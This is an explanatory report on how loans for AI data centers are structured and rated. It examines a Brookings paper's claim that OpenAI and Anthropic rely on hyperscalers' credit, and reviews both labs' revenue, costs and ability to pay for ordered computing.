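# The credit quality of OpenAI and Anthropic in the Brookings analysis of AI data center financing

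## How contracts for computing power support loans for data centers

The AI labs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly rent the very large data centers they need to train and run their frontier models. Other firms own the buildings and chips, and borrow much of the money to pay for them. Banks and investment funds make these loans because a customer has signed a contract to pay for the computing power for years. The safety of a loan therefore depends on the customer's credit quality, meaning how likely it is to pay what it owes in full and on time. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that the two labs largely rely on the credit of stronger firms.

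In the March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of one 200-megawatt campus for AI training at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the data center, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for chips and other computer equipment. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), need for new computing between 2025 and 2028. These firms used to pay for most of their investment from their own cash flow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, show that spending has outgrown this cash flow. They count more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly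 with borrowers and usually hold them until they fall due.

### The path of one dollar

Suppose a hospital pays a lab $1 to use its model. The split here is illustrative, since real contracts differ. The lab spends 60 cents on computing power from a cloud company. The cloud company uses most of that for chips, electricity, staff and its own profit, and pays 15 cents in rent for the building. Its landlord is a project company, which exists only to own this one data center. The project company spends a little under 1 cent on running costs, pays its lenders 11 cents in interest and principal, and has a little over 3 cents left for its owners.

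The hospital has promised very little and can often cancel at short notice. The lab has signed a compute contract, an agreement to pay for capacity over several years. The cloud company has promised the lab that capacity and has separately promised the landlord rent for perhaps 15 years. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (Clifford Chance, 2026) describes 15 years as a common first term for a lease. The project company must deliver a finished building with working power to its tenant by an agreed date, and must give its lenders a claim on the rent that ranks ahead of its shareholders' claim. The lenders have committed to supply the money during construction.

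The commitments behind these loans differ greatly in length. A lab owes payments for years but funds them with revenue from customers who may leave next month. Chips and buildings also tend to have separate loans, because chips age faster. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports a five-year lease on a large order of chips and a ten-year initial lease at one of the sites that will house them.

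The lender's risk depends heavily on who leases the data center and what other income that tenant has. A hyperscaler that signed the lease owes the rent even if the lab stops buying computing power, and can pay it from other income. If the tenant is the lab itself, or a cloud company with few other customers, a missed payment by the lab soon causes the lender to go unpaid.

### How lenders finance a single data center

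Developers usually fund the construction of such a data center through project finance. As S&P Global Ratings' *General Project Finance Rating Methodology* (2022) defines it, lenders rely mainly on the cash that one project generates and have little or no claim on the developer's other property. If a developer with ten sites defaults on the loan for one, it can lose that site to the lenders and keep the other nine.

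A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction, is the legal device that makes this possible. It holds the asset, the contract and the debt, and its founding documents restrict it from doing other business or borrowing more. Lenders fix the order in which the SPV pays out its cash, known as a cash flow waterfall. The money typically goes first to running costs and taxes, then to interest and principal, then to reserve accounts, and finally to the owners.

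In this section's running example, a project costs $1 billion, of which lenders put in $800 million and the developer puts in $200 million. Leverage, or debt as a share of the value of the assets, is therefore 80 percent. That is high for an ordinary company, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects leverage of 70 to 80 percent on data center buildings and their power equipment. With a 7 percent interest rate and equal payments over 15 years, the project owes about $88 million a year. Its tenant pays $120 million a year in rent, of which $114 million remains after operating costs.

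Dividing $114 million in cash flow by $88 million in debt payments gives a debt service coverage ratio of 1.3. Cash flow could fall by 23 percent before the project had too little to pay its lenders. Lenders want a higher ratio when cash flow is less steady. Under S&P Global Ratings' method, a project in the lowest band of operating risk needs a ratio of at least 1.10 in its worst year to start out in the BBB range, the lowest many lenders accept. A project at 7 or 8 on the agency's 12-point risk scale needs at least 1.60.

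A take-or-pay term in the contract keeps the cash steady by obliging the customer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A customer that has reserved 100 megawatts for $10 million a month and uses only 40 still owes $10 million. Sellers of liquefied natural gas rely on the same term. S&P Global Ratings' *Capacity, Contracting, And Counterparties* (2018) describes buyers who still owed payment after low demand led them to cancel a cargo. The law firm Clifford Chance calls a tenant's right to terminate a data center lease for convenience "a non-starter from a ratings perspective". The firm also advises landlords to cap the rent reductions tenants can claim for poor service, and to make tenants pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that the rent resembles the fixed payments on a bond.

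Take-or-pay terms protect the lender if the customer no longer needs the computers, but much less if the customer runs out of money. Similarly, the coverage ratio's 23 percent cushion helps if some of the rent goes unpaid, but all of the rent may stop if a sole tenant defaults. That leaves the reserve account. Moody's *Generic Project Finance Methodology* (2022) sets the standard reserve for a fully contracted project at six months of debt payments, which is $44 million in the example.

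Lenders can divide the remaining risk among themselves by splitting the debt into tranches, which are repaid in a set order. Suppose the $800 million consists of a $600 million senior tranche and a $200 million junior tranche, and a sale after default brings in $650 million. Senior lenders are repaid in full, while junior lenders get $50 million and lose $150 million. Junior lenders would have charged a higher interest rate from the start for taking this greater risk.

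A backstop is a promise by a third party outside the project to cover some or all of the payments if the main payer defaults. A backstop of up to $100 million for all the lenders would reduce the $150 million loss to $50 million. The protection depends on the terms, since a backstop may cover only the senior tranche, stop at a fixed sum, or begin only when the tenant moves in.

Project loans are often temporary. Once a site is finished and the tenant is paying, the owner can repay the construction lenders by selling bonds backed by the rent. S&P Global's *Data center risk if AI promises fade* counts about $50 billion of securitized debt of this kind between 2021 and September 2025. The bond buyers rely on the same lease as the construction lenders, who also need investors to still want the bonds when the site is finished.

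### Why the payer's rating limits the project's rating

Rating agencies grade debt by credit risk. S&P's main grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to lower grades, with plus and minus signs marking smaller steps called notches. Debt rated BBB- or above by S&P, or Baa3 or above by Moody's, is investment grade.

If a project has one payer and no guarantor, it is at least as risky for lenders as the payer is, because the project can also fail for its own reasons. Suppose the payer has a 10 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and the building has an independent 3 percent chance of failing, perhaps because its power supply proves unreliable. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97, or 12.7 percent. Better engineering can reduce that figure toward 10 percent but not below it.

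The rating agencies have formal rules based on this reasoning. S&P Global Ratings assesses how badly a counterparty's failure would hurt a project and how easily the project could replace that counterparty. A clause that permits replacement is not enough, because there must also be other customers willing to take the same service at a similar price. S&P holds that the risk from the party that supplies the revenue "cannot be fully mitigated", so that party's credit always limits the project's rating to a level close to the party's own. In a narrow exception, S&P may set the limit two notches above the credit of an irreplaceable customer that is in distress but keeps paying. Under a similar rule at Moody's, when a project depends heavily on one buyer (the off-taker), the buyer's credit profile "typically acts as a constraint on the project's rating". Moody's usually finds heavy dependence when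 the buyer has contracted for a tenth or more of the revenue and the project meets a need specific to that buyer.

Whether a landlord could replace a data center's tenant is partly a matter of judgment. Power connections are scarce, so in a strong market another firm might take over the space. But Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own many data centers and rent others, and that in a slump they may move work out of the rented ones. The landlord would then be looking for a tenant when the most likely candidates were giving up space.

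People in finance often call this kind of rule a "weak link" approach, though rating agencies use the phrase for several different things. In *Swap Counterparty* (2014), the Japanese rating agency JCR uses it to mean that the rating of certain packaged securities follows the weaker of the underlying assets and the counterparty. In S&P Global Ratings' *Project Finance Framework Methodology* (2014), an earlier version of its criteria, a "weak-link assessment" compares two periods in a project's life. If construction merits BB+ and operation merits BBB-, the project gets BB+ until construction is finished. S&P treats the payer separately, as counterparty risk, but there the lower grade also sets the rating. For example, the lowest-rated buyer governs the rating of Cameron LNG, a gas export project, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Our Views On Emerging Credit Risks In Rating LNG Transactions*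 (2018).

If a creditworthy third party unconditionally and irrevocably guarantees the payer's obligation, S&P Global Ratings looks to the guarantor's credit instead of the payer's. When two tenants are each liable for the whole rent, S&P uses the stronger tenant's credit. If each owes only its own share, the weaker tenant's credit caps S&P's assessment, unless the project could readily replace the tenants, in which case S&P uses a weighted average of their credit.

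A project that serves an unrated lab can still reach investment grade with a hyperscaler's backing. Clifford Chance reviewed data center bonds from 2025 and 2026 and found that a bond's rating tracks the tenant's own when an investment-grade hyperscaler signs the lease and backs the rent for the life of the bond. The support may be a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the shortfall if the site sells for less than an agreed sum. Bonds fell below investment grade when the tenant had no rating, or when the hyperscaler's support was capped, absent or delayed until rent began. The firm writes that a better-drafted lease can improve a rating, but only up to the limit set by the tenant and the guarantee.

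A counterparty's credit can still affect a project's credit after the loan has closed. S&P Global Ratings' *Industry Report Card* (2019) attributes some project upgrades to improved credit among counterparties that had held the ratings down, and some downgrades to exposure to counterparties. A lender to a data center is therefore exposed to the tenant's credit and has to monitor the tenant's finances for as long as the debt is outstanding.

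### What a lender expects to lose, and what the interest rate implies

The chance of default is only part of the risk, because lenders usually recover something. The standard formula is:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

If the $800 million loan had a 10 percent chance of default within five years, and lenders would lose 40 percent of what they were owed in a default, the expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.40 × $800 million, or $32 million. The actual loss would most likely be zero, and otherwise about $320 million, but a lender with many similar, unrelated loans should see losses average about $32 million per loan.

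Moody's estimates that each notch down within investment grade raises expected losses by about 60 percent on average, so a three-notch drop, such as from A3 to Baa3, roughly quadruples them. Agencies differ on how much recovery should count toward a rating. The Association of Corporate Treasurers explains in *What is a credit rating?* that a rating can reflect both the chance of default and the loss that follows. S&P, however, keeps its recovery analysis separate when it rates project debt.

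The calculation also runs in reverse, from the price of a loan to the chance of default. The credit spread, s, is the extra interest per year that a borrower pays above a safe rate. Let L be the share lost on default and h the yearly rate of default. A lender that wants only to break even needs the spread to cover the expected yearly loss, so s = h × L, and h = s/L. If that rate stays constant, the chance of getting through five years without a default is exp(−5h), which gives:

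five-year probability of default ≈ 1 − exp(−5s/L)

In the example, an expected loss of $32 million over five years comes to 0.8 percent of the loan per year. Putting s = 0.008 and L = 0.4 into the formula returns 9.5 percent, close to the 10 percent at the start. (The small gap arises because the 0.8 percent ignores the fact that a loan stops paying its spread once it defaults.)

Actual spreads imply much higher default probabilities. Aldasoro and colleagues report that private credit loans to AI-related firms carry an average spread of 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate and run for an average of 4.7 years. The formula implies a five-year default probability of 40 percent if lenders lose 60 percent on default, and 54 percent if they lose 40 percent. The result depends heavily on this loss rate, L, which nobody knows well for buildings and chips of this kind.

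As a forecast, 40 percent is almost certainly too high. Loans to firms in other sectors carry nearly the same spread, 6.1 points, and private credit funds are unlikely to expect two in five of their borrowers to default. The formula overstates the probability of default because it treats the whole spread as payment for expected losses. Part of the spread covers the cost of arranging the loan, part compensates investors for holding something they cannot easily sell, and part is a risk premium. Defaults tend to cluster in bad times, when investors are also losing money elsewhere, so investors demand more than the average loss. Suppose a one-year loan has a true default probability of 2 percent and L is 60 percent. A spread of 1.2 points would cover the expected loss. If investors insist on 3 points, the one-year version of the formula gives a default probability of 4.9 percent, more than twice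 the true figure.

For this reason the market-implied probability usually exceeds the true one, and it works better for comparing similar loans than for predicting defaults. It can still be too low if lenders underestimate the risk. Aldasoro and colleagues raise that possibility for AI. They note that lenders price these loans like any others, while share prices reflect expectations of extraordinary growth, and that the two are hard to reconcile.

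### What lenders and builders can lose

If the tenant defaults, the first loss falls on the $200 million of equity from the builder, meaning the developer that owns the project company. If the default happens early on and the site sells for $900 million, the lenders recover their $800 million and the builder loses $100 million. If the site sells for $600 million, the builder loses its entire $200 million and the lenders lose $200 million of principal. Lenders also miss about $56 million a year in interest in this example while they look for a buyer or a new tenant, and the reserve account would cover less than one year of that.

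In return for taking the first losses, the builder keeps what is left after debt service, about $26 million a year, or 13 percent of its investment. It would normally lose no more than this investment, because the lenders have no claim on its other property. The main exception is a promise to finish the building. In one of the projects for Anthropic that Epoch AI describes, the developer TeraWulf committed to fund completion. Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building.

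Such a promise can cost the builder more than its original stake. If construction runs $100 million over budget and the site later sells for $600 million, the builder in the example loses $300 million, 50 percent more than it planned to risk. If the tenant fails during construction, the builder may have to keep paying for a data center that no longer has a customer.

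## What the Brookings paper says about the credit quality of tenants

Van Nieuwerburgh applies this lender's reasoning to the whole American buildout. He circulated a first draft dated March 20, 2026, and revised it on September 4 for the conference of the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, an economics journal. He then issued the paper on October 5 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs the conference and the journal, but the views are his own, and Brookings takes no institutional position on any issue.

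He argues that the buildout costs more than the hyperscalers' businesses bring in, so they are turning to outside investors. Those investors commit money for many years and want a tenant that is very likely to keep paying. Hyperscalers have the credit ratings to qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not. The labs therefore get computing power through contracts with hyperscalers, whose credit supports the loans.

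### The cost of the buildout and the turn to outside investors

In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. He projects that developers in the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost $7.5 trillion. Rising prices and early spending on the later sites bring his total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of GDP.

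The estimate is not precise enough to justify two decimal places. In March he multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same $41 billion per gigawatt and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP, so his total rose by a quarter in less than six months. He discussed the newer figure with Aaron Klein, a senior fellow at Brookings, in the October Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question*. In *史上最大投资潮！*, a Chinese article with a translation of the interview, Xu Chao (许超) reports that the estimate assumes costs per megawatt rise 4 percent a year. Faster economic growth would lower the share of GDP only a little. The share would be about 3.5 percent if nominal GDP grew 5 percent a year, and about 3 percent if AI raised real growth to 4 percent.

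Even 3 percent of GDP would exceed the railroad boom, the largest earlier investment boom, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 2.2 percent a year between 1870 and 1890. He told Klein that the historical figures are not fully comparable. Railroad investment passed 4 percent of GDP in some years, and the data leave out locomotives and railroad cars.

The size of the buildout matters to the credit argument because it determines how much outside money is needed. The five hyperscalers raised their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. For the first time, that would exceed the firms' combined operating cash flow, which is the cash their ordinary business brings in before they pay for investment. Even if they paid nothing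 to shareholders, they would have to borrow, draw on savings, sell assets or find partners. If the country built only half as much as he projects, the average cost would be about $640 billion a year, and the hyperscalers could pay for far more of it themselves.

They already borrow heavily in their own names. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Sales in the first half of 2026 exceeded the 2025 total. According to the article, these firms are not in financial difficulty. Van Nieuwerburgh does not expect higher interest rates to slow them much. He told reporters that they are "so gung-ho to build these things" (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

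Van Nieuwerburgh thinks hyperscalers also use outside capital to protect their credit ratings and share prices. A hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in a project, signs a long lease and sometimes adds guarantees, while most of the project's debt stays off its balance sheet. The Bank for International Settlements calls this "shadow borrowing". Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's finding that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. A lender who relies on a hyperscaler's lease is therefore one of many creditors relying on the same firm.

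Morgan Stanley expects equity to cover about 60 percent of its $2.9 trillion estimate and debt to cover 40 percent. About $800 billion of the debt would come from private credit funds, $200 billion from corporate borrowing, and $150 billion from structured finance, in which investors buy claims on a project's cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that debt's share is higher for buildings, because hyperscalers put much of their own money into chips while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power equipment.

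On his $8.2 billion campus, for example, debt of 40 percent would be $3.3 billion. If the owner borrows 75 percent of the $2.6 billion cost of the building and its power equipment, that takes up about $2 billion, leaving $1.3 billion, or only 24 percent of the cost of the chips. The building's lenders therefore have a much thinner equity cushion than the average for the whole campus suggests, and depend more on the tenant.

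### What the drafts say about the labs

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calls the main tenants' credit quality "a central feature enabling this shift from owning to renting". In September he writes that hyperscaler tenants "make these structures financeable".

The March passage on the two labs is only two sentences long. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that many frontier AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, lack a public credit rating and "would not, on their own, be able to support ...". Instead, he writes, they get capacity through agreements with hyperscalers, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness". In the introduction to the September draft, he writes more generally that "frontier AI firms" gain access to infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets. He doesn't name either lab or mention ratings there.

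A lab can pay less for computing power if a hyperscaler with stronger credit signs the lease. Suppose, using invented rates, that a landlord can borrow at 6 percent with a hyperscaler as tenant but at 9 percent with a lab. On the $800 million loan from the earlier example, the difference is $24 million in interest in the first year. A hyperscaler that signs the lease and resells the computing power to the lab can keep part of that saving as its fee and still charge the lab less than it would pay alone. In return, the hyperscaler takes the risk that the lab stops paying while the rent is still due. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft, such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk".

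The March statement combines a fact, that the labs have no credit rating, with a judgment, that they could not support large financings alone. A missing rating does not prove weak credit, since a firm may never have asked an agency for one. The draft gives no figures for either lab's revenue, cash or debt, and cites no source for the judgment. The judgment is still plausible, because Clifford Chance found, as described in the previous section, that data center bonds fell below investment grade when the tenant had no rating. A rating below investment grade makes borrowing on a lab's credit more expensive, but does not show that it is impossible.

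OpenAI and Anthropic may also soon have public credit ratings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* describes rating them as a coming test of the agencies' nerve. A public rating would give lenders a direct measure of each lab's credit quality, but a lab with a low rating would depend on firms with stronger credit as much as it does now.

Epoch AI's research suggests a narrower version of the judgment. Epoch AI finds that investors appear willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term payments, at least if more established firms back part of the risk. It therefore thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. In the deals it examines, Google and Broadcom provide this backing, and both profit from supplying Anthropic's chips. Broadcom is not one of Van Nieuwerburgh's five hyperscalers, so a lab can rely on another firm's credit without buying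 from a hyperscaler that holds the lease. However, the lender may be less well protected if that firm backs only part of the rent.

The March draft also treats the five hyperscalers as one class of investment-grade tenant. Differences within that class matter to lenders, since Moody's estimates that a three-notch drop in rating roughly quadruples expected losses. Not all of the labs' contracts lead to a hyperscaler, either. OpenAI also buys computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company that is itself a risky borrower. The paper's detailed case is Meta's Hyperion data center, which has a highly rated tenant, so it does not test the claim about the labs.

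### When a strong tenant is not enough

Van Nieuwerburgh does not treat a hyperscaler's lease as complete protection. He wrote in March that hyperscalers depend financially on demand for AI and sell to a fairly small number of large AI developers and business clients. A fall in demand could therefore weaken the tenant and reduce the building's value at the same time.

If a slump doubles a tenant's five-year probability of default from 2 to 4 percent and raises the share that lenders lose on default from 40 to 60 percent, the expected loss triples from 0.8 to 2.4 percent of the loan. A lender who estimates the two numbers separately, from ordinary years, will miss this combined effect.

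Delays can hurt lenders even when the tenant is creditworthy. If chips or power equipment arrive late, a site may have less working capacity than its lenders expected and earn less rent. The same shortage could raise the value of sites that already work. A lender cannot judge from the tenant's rating whether the site it has financed will be delayed or is already working.

There is some evidence that investors already see data centers as more exposed to the wider economy. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the beta of listed data center landlords, which measures how strongly their shares move with the stock market, rose from roughly 0.5 in earlier periods to around 1 in recent years. A beta of 0.5 means that the shares tend to fall 5 percent when the market falls 10 percent. Over the past three years, the landlords' shares also moved as closely with stocks outside AI as with AI stocks. However,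 these figures measure the risk to shareholders, who take losses before lenders do. They weaken the idea that long leases make data centers a safe, separate investment, but they don't show that tenants are more likely to default.

### The revenue test

Brown reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the infrastructure would need $3.7 trillion in annual revenue within six years, roughly 9 percent of GDP, to earn a 10 percent return. Reuters reported the estimate the same day, September 24, and compared it with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion, which would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year to reach that level by 2032.

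Ten percent of $10.3 trillion is only about $1 trillion, so most of the required revenue must cover other things. One is the cost of the assets themselves, which wear out or become obsolete. The yearly revenue that repays a cost C over n years with a return of r is:

yearly revenue = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Two-thirds of the investment, about $6.9 trillion, goes to chips and other computer equipment. If this equipment lasts five years, a 10 percent return requires $1.8 trillion a year. The other $3.4 trillion, for buildings and power, requires $0.4 trillion a year if those assets last 20 years. The total is $2.2 trillion a year, not counting the cost of electricity, staff or research. This is only a rough check on the size of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, because it assumes all the assets come into use at once. The total depends heavily on how long the computer equipment lasts, and would fall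 to $1.8 trillion if it lasted seven years instead of five.

The growth rate that Reuters reported is about right. Revenue must grow about 83 percent a year to rise from $100 billion to $3.7 trillion, a 37-fold increase, in six years. At that pace, the two labs' revenue would reach $1.1 trillion in the fourth year and $2 trillion in the fifth, then grow by another $1.7 trillion in the sixth.

But the comparison is between the revenue a whole industry needs and the current revenue of two firms. Hyperscalers also use these data centers for their own AI products and other cloud customers. The labs need to grow by 83 percent a year only if they must earn all of the $3.7 trillion themselves. The table shows the growth they need for smaller shares.

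| The two labs' share of the $3.7 trillion | Their revenue in 2032 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 trillion | 83% |
| 50% | $1.85 trillion | 63% |
| 25% | $925 billion | 45% |
| 10% | $370 billion | 24% |

If the labs' share is smaller, they need to earn less, but other firms must earn the rest. The test is therefore a better measure of whether the industry is building too much than of whether either lab can pay its bills.

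The labs sell to customers around the world, so American buyers would not have to spend the full 9 percent of American GDP. However, only part of a lab's revenue goes to infrastructure. In the previous section's example, the lab paid its cloud provider 60 cents of each dollar and kept 40. If the $3.7 trillion means payments for computing power, and every seller of AI kept the same share, customers would have to spend about $6.2 trillion.

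In a hypothetical from PIMCO, a large bond investor, 4.9 billion people use AI every month and each brings in $20 a month. The industry would then earn about $1.2 trillion a year, less than a third of $3.7 trillion. Reaching $3.7 trillion would require about $63 a month from each user. PIMCO also estimates that if savings on labor were the only benefit, labor's share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points to justify the $1.2 trillion. New products and faster growth could reduce that figure, so it is an upper estimate of the loss of income to workers.

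Lenders can also be repaid in full when the investment earns much less than 10 percent. Suppose a project has 80 percent debt at 7 percent interest. The interest takes 5.6 percent of the project's value each year, so in a year when the project earns 10 percent, the owners keep 4.4 percent. Since they put in only a fifth of the money, they earn 22 percent on their stake. If the project's return, after setting aside money to replace its assets, fell to 5.6 percent, the owners would earn nothing, but the lenders would still receive all their interest. The industry could therefore miss the revenue target by a wide margin, and leave its shareholders with poor returns, before lenders lost money.

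That protection weakens if low revenue lasts and the tenant runs short of money. Compared with the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on the AI revenue that the test measures and on investors who expect that revenue to grow.

### Van Nieuwerburgh's cautions and the response to the paper

Van Nieuwerburgh does not predict a default by either lab or a financial crisis. In the March draft, he writes that none of the risks he lists "imply that adverse outcomes are imminent". He also considers it "premature to conclude that the sector poses systemic risk" of the kind seen in past credit booms. He describes a more optimistic case in which demand for computing stays strong, models keep improving, and well-funded hyperscalers and governments continue to support the industry. He thinks the useful question is under what conditions the risks could become systemic.

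He is more pointed when speaking to journalists. Brown reports him saying that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply" and that prices will then collapse. He also said that the risks are "coming to a pension fund near you". An oversupply would reduce the value of the buildings behind the loans, but tenants with long leases would still owe their rent, so his forecast does not contradict his caution about systemic risk. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, he explains that investors in big buildouts often borrow too much and then lose money on some projects, but he adds that this "doesn't mean these are not important, productive investments."

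The paper did not receive the formal criticism usual at this conference. The agenda for Brookings' *Fall 2026 Conference* (2026) lists two discussants for each of the five papers that had their own sessions. It lists none for the 75-minute panel on AI and policy that Van Nieuwerburgh's paper shared with two others. The journal usually publishes final papers, comments and a summary of the general discussion several months after a conference.

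In the October podcast, Klein challenged Van Nieuwerburgh by comparing the data center deals to the structured investment vehicles of 2008, companies that banks set up to hold long-term mortgage debt. These vehicles funded themselves with short-term loans and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans. According to Xu, Van Nieuwerburgh saw a resemblance but pointed out that most data center projects match long-term assets with long-term debt. He added that Meta, the tenant at Hyperion, has investment-grade credit and sound finances.

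His answer is convincing for a completed building with a long bond and a strong tenant. It applies less well to a site under construction, whose owner may need to replace a short loan with bonds when the work ends. It also leaves out the mismatch between the labs' long commitments and their short customer contracts.

His preliminary count is that these structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He told Klein that a slump might resemble 2001, when share prices fell but banks stayed healthy, or 2008, when damaged banks cut lending across the economy. He thinks nobody yet has the measurements to tell which is more likely.

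Van Nieuwerburgh therefore wants regulators to require better disclosure rather than stop the investment. According to Xu, he wants them to record, for each large project, who owns the asset, who holds the debt, who signed the lease, who guarantees construction and resale value, and who bears the loss if demand falls short. For projects that serve OpenAI or Anthropic, a lender would also need to know how much of the tenant's rent depends on the lab's payments, which the name on the lease does not show.

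## How able OpenAI and Anthropic are to pay for the computing they have ordered

OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have enough money to pay their bills for 2027, even if their revenue stops growing. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from share sales in November and could pay for nearly all the computing it has ordered through 2030 without further revenue growth. OpenAI spends about twice as much as it earns, and it would run out of cash early in 2028 if its revenue stalled while its spending rose as planned.

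The evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic had to file a registration statement, or S-1, with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission before it could list its shares, and the amended version it filed on November 10 includes its payment schedule. OpenAI is still private. Its figures come mostly from documents it gave investors and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and some have changed by tens of billions of dollars within weeks.

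### Revenue

Labs often quote annualized revenue, or run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is what accounting rules let a company record for services it has already delivered. Neither is the same as cash received, because customers may pay before or after they use the service. A lab that earned $2 billion in June and $3 billion in July would have a July run rate of $36 billion, but recognized revenue of only $5 billion for the two months.

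Anthropic recognized $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so revenue grew 47 percent in three months and about twelvefold in a year. The annual run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from $47 billion in May, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion, so a lender who uses the $81 billion figure is assuming that customers will keep spending at October's pace.

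OpenAI recognized $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal expectations.

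OpenAI's run rate is also partly a forecast. It combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its other products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before. A careful lender would give more weight to the $10 billion of recognized revenue.

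Until this autumn OpenAI had grown very fast. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If its run rate is still $50 billion at the start of 2027, OpenAI would have to grow about 11 percent every month to meet that year's target, and its run rate would reach $175 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic grew at about that rate between May and October, so the target is not impossible, but OpenAI would have to start growing that fast almost at once.

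Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Rijo reports that at the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. OpenAI also has a very large consumer business, though companies now provide more than half of its revenue. It began showing advertisements in February, and by August its annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion.

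Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Demand also seems to depend on how well people like each lab's latest model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames part of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on several unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was also unpopular.

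### Costs and cash flow

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI lab is mostly computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Its revenue was $16.29 billion, so 45 percent was left after this spending. The spending probably includes computing for training new models, which gross margin usually excludes. If so, Anthropic's gross margin was higher than 45 percent.

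Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the amount Anthropic earned for each dollar of infrastructure cost rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

In the third quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributes the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of spending on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Without the donation charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rentals are a less worrying cause of a loss than weak sales would be, because Anthropic needed them to serve demand that exceeded the capacity it had ordered. Their high price also explains why the lab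 signs long contracts despite the risk.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half has almost no bearing on its ability to pay. The company had issued notes that convert into its shares. When the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record the notes' higher value as a loss, though no cash left the company. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over those six months. It spent $482 million of that on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Tully expects equipment spending to rise steeply because Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips for data centers that other firms operate.

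OpenAI's operating loss widened from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. But 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, notes that the loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. These figures exclude share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it brings that quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

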